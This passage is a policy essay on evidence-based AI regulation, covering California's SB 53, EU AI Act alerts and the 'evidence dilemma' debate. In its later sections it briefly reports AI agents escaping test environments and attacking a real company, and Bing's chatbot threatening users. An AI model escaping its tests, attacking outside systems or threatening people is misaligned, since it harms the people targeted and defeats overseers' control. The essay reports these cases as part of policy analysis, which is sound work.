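Other uses seem more decorative. British ministers included a doubling time in their letter on cyber threats, but their advice did not depend on it, and the Indian government appealed to Stanford's ranking. Nobody appears to have studied systematically how often the monitors' findings appear in laws, hearings or national strategies, or what happened afterwards. Officials may also use a report in private without citing it, so the public record could understate the reports' influence as well as exaggerate it.

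To show that a report changed a decision, one would want to compare the policy before and after the report, and have a reason to attribute the change to it. California offers the closest example. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, insisting that the state's approach rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a group of experts, who delivered their advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025.

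Three weeks later, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded a newer bill, SB 53, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* states that the new provisions draw on the group's recommendations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also concluded, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), that the final law adopts key elements of the experts' report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

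Wiener wanted to legislate before the experts reported. He had also written the vetoed bill, and had introduced SB 53 in January, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial record of the law. The report mainly changed what the bill contained, and it probably made the bill easier for Newsom to sign.

It also had advantages that the regular monitors lack. The governor had asked for it, it made recommendations, and a legislator had a bill ready to amend. The International AI Safety Report goes to many governments at once and recommends nothing. The lack of recommendations helps countries that disagree to accept the same document, but also makes its effect on any one law much harder to see.

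### Yearly reviews in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that it applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each model they release. The law requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks, but it sets no standard for these documents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

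The law also requires the state to keep watching. An analysis for the California Legislature sets out two yearly duties.

- By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to change the law's definitions.
- From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the details made anonymous.

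An obvious question for the first review is whether the threshold is still low enough. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, which is within the International AI Safety Report's range, a developer who needed 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model when the law took effect could train an equally capable one a year later with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is well below the threshold, so the law would not cover the new model. The department has to consider technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But it can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature can ignore.

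The incident summaries should contain cases that never reached the news. Their anonymity protects trade secrets, but when a law covers so few companies, it may also prevent readers from telling whether ten incidents came from one careless developer or from ten different ones.

As of early December 2026, it is too soon to know how useful either duty will be. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so other states may look to California's first review. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, argues that how California carries out the law will also matter abroad. Three of the thirteen, including Singer, helped write the advice the law draws on, so they are partly assessing the results of their own work.

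### Alerts in EU law

The EU's AI Act lets experts alert regulators without waiting for a yearly date. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI companies. Under Article 90, the panel can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for counting as one with systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

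The European Commission may then ask the company for documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission does not have to do any of this. An alert would have had less effect before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models.

This arrangement is useful because it is fast. An alert can follow a worrying test within weeks, while AI can change a great deal between yearly reviews. But the panel needs information before it can suspect anything, and it will often have to start from public sources, including the monitors' reports. It can also ask the Commission to request documents from a company. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish the alerts, so outsiders may never learn that the panel sent one or that the Commission decided to do nothing.

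### The evidence dilemma, step by step

California and the EU have both tried to build a way of learning into their laws, because their legislators had to act before the evidence was firm. Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" describes that position. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI's abilities change faster than researchers can establish what risks they bring.
2. Some of the possible harms are serious, so waiting for conclusive evidence could be very costly.
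3. A rule based on weak evidence may not work, and it may be hard to remove once it is in place.
4. Governments cannot avoid the choice, because doing nothing is also a policy.

A government therefore risks a serious mistake whether it acts now or waits. The first premise is well supported, since several findings in the monitors' reports went out of date within months. The second is the most disputed, because most of the harms it depends on have not happened.

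The reports describe the dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues name a risk on each side: acting early may entrench ineffective rules, and waiting may expose society to harm. The UN panel, which takes the idea from them, puts more stress on the danger of acting too late. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, also warn that conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm. When they describe the dilemma, they mention the difficulty of acting on limited information but not the damage a bad rule could do. A minister who read only the UN panel's version or theirs would get an argument for acting rather than the choice that Bengio and colleagues present.

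The dilemma also rests on an unstated premise that evidence arrives at the same speed whatever governments do. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reject this premise in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to release it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects of AI are also hard to measure, and the worst accidents may give no warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

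A government that waits for firm evidence under these conditions may be waiting for something that only regulation would produce. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed rules for years by calling for more research. That history is a reason to ask who is calling for more evidence, but it does not show that the call is wrong. Strong evidence of tobacco's harm already existed, whereas for some AI risks such evidence is missing.

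To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information.

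They list 15 such policies, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California has since adopted several of the others through SB 53, which is almost entirely a process law. The governor had demanded more evidence, which delayed the state's legislation by a year but did not prevent it.

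Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the drawbacks. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registering a model "practically negligible", which is fair for one form but less so for 15 duties together. Companies would also write most of the documents themselves, and if the law sets no standard for them, as in California, regulators may receive a lot of material they cannot compare. Still, Casper and colleagues make a good argument for compulsory documents, which is that companies with no legal duty tend to avoid writing down dangers that an opponent could use against them in court.

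### How much evidence is enough?

Casper and colleagues wrote partly in response to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. They point out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not list. Its publishers later added a general note that some authors had other affiliations.

By July 2025 the two sides had moved much closer. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* summarises a newer article by Bommasani and nineteen others, who accept that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They want governments to get evidence produced faster. Companies would test models before release and tell the public more about their safety practices, and governments would monitor harm after release. Outside researchers would get legal protection,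 because a company's terms of service can forbid the attacks that a safety test requires. The scholars also recommend measuring "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or other existing technology.

This is a good test for many risks. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner nothing beyond what is in a library book, a rule for chatbots will not prevent the crime. The test works less well for risks with no earlier technology to compare against, such as AI agents that break out of a test environment and attack another company.

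Others have the opposite worry, that governments will regulate based on speculation, and Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI more advanced than today's, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. If they are right, a rule based on such an estimate is arbitrary, and wording a report more carefully would not help.

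Events in 2026 weakened this objection for some risks. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July, so regulators can now study cases of agents escaping from tests. The objection still applies to human extinction or an AI-made pandemic, where no such cases exist.

In a guide supported by the Quebec institute Mila, the researchers Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé propose that governments prepare for harms whose probability they don't know by reducing society's weak points, limiting how far any harm can spread and keeping the ability to change course. For example, a hospital that can work without its computers for a day is safer whether an attack is likely or not. But a government cannot protect everything, and it still needs a rough idea of which attacks are most probable to decide how much to spend on hospitals and how much on power stations.

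Nearly everyone in this debate now supports rules that produce evidence, but they still disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it restricts a model. In the summer of 2026, the US government asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to new models because of their cyber abilities. That was a substantive step in Casper and colleagues' sense, though it was a request. The government has not published its framework for assessing such models, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence justified the step.
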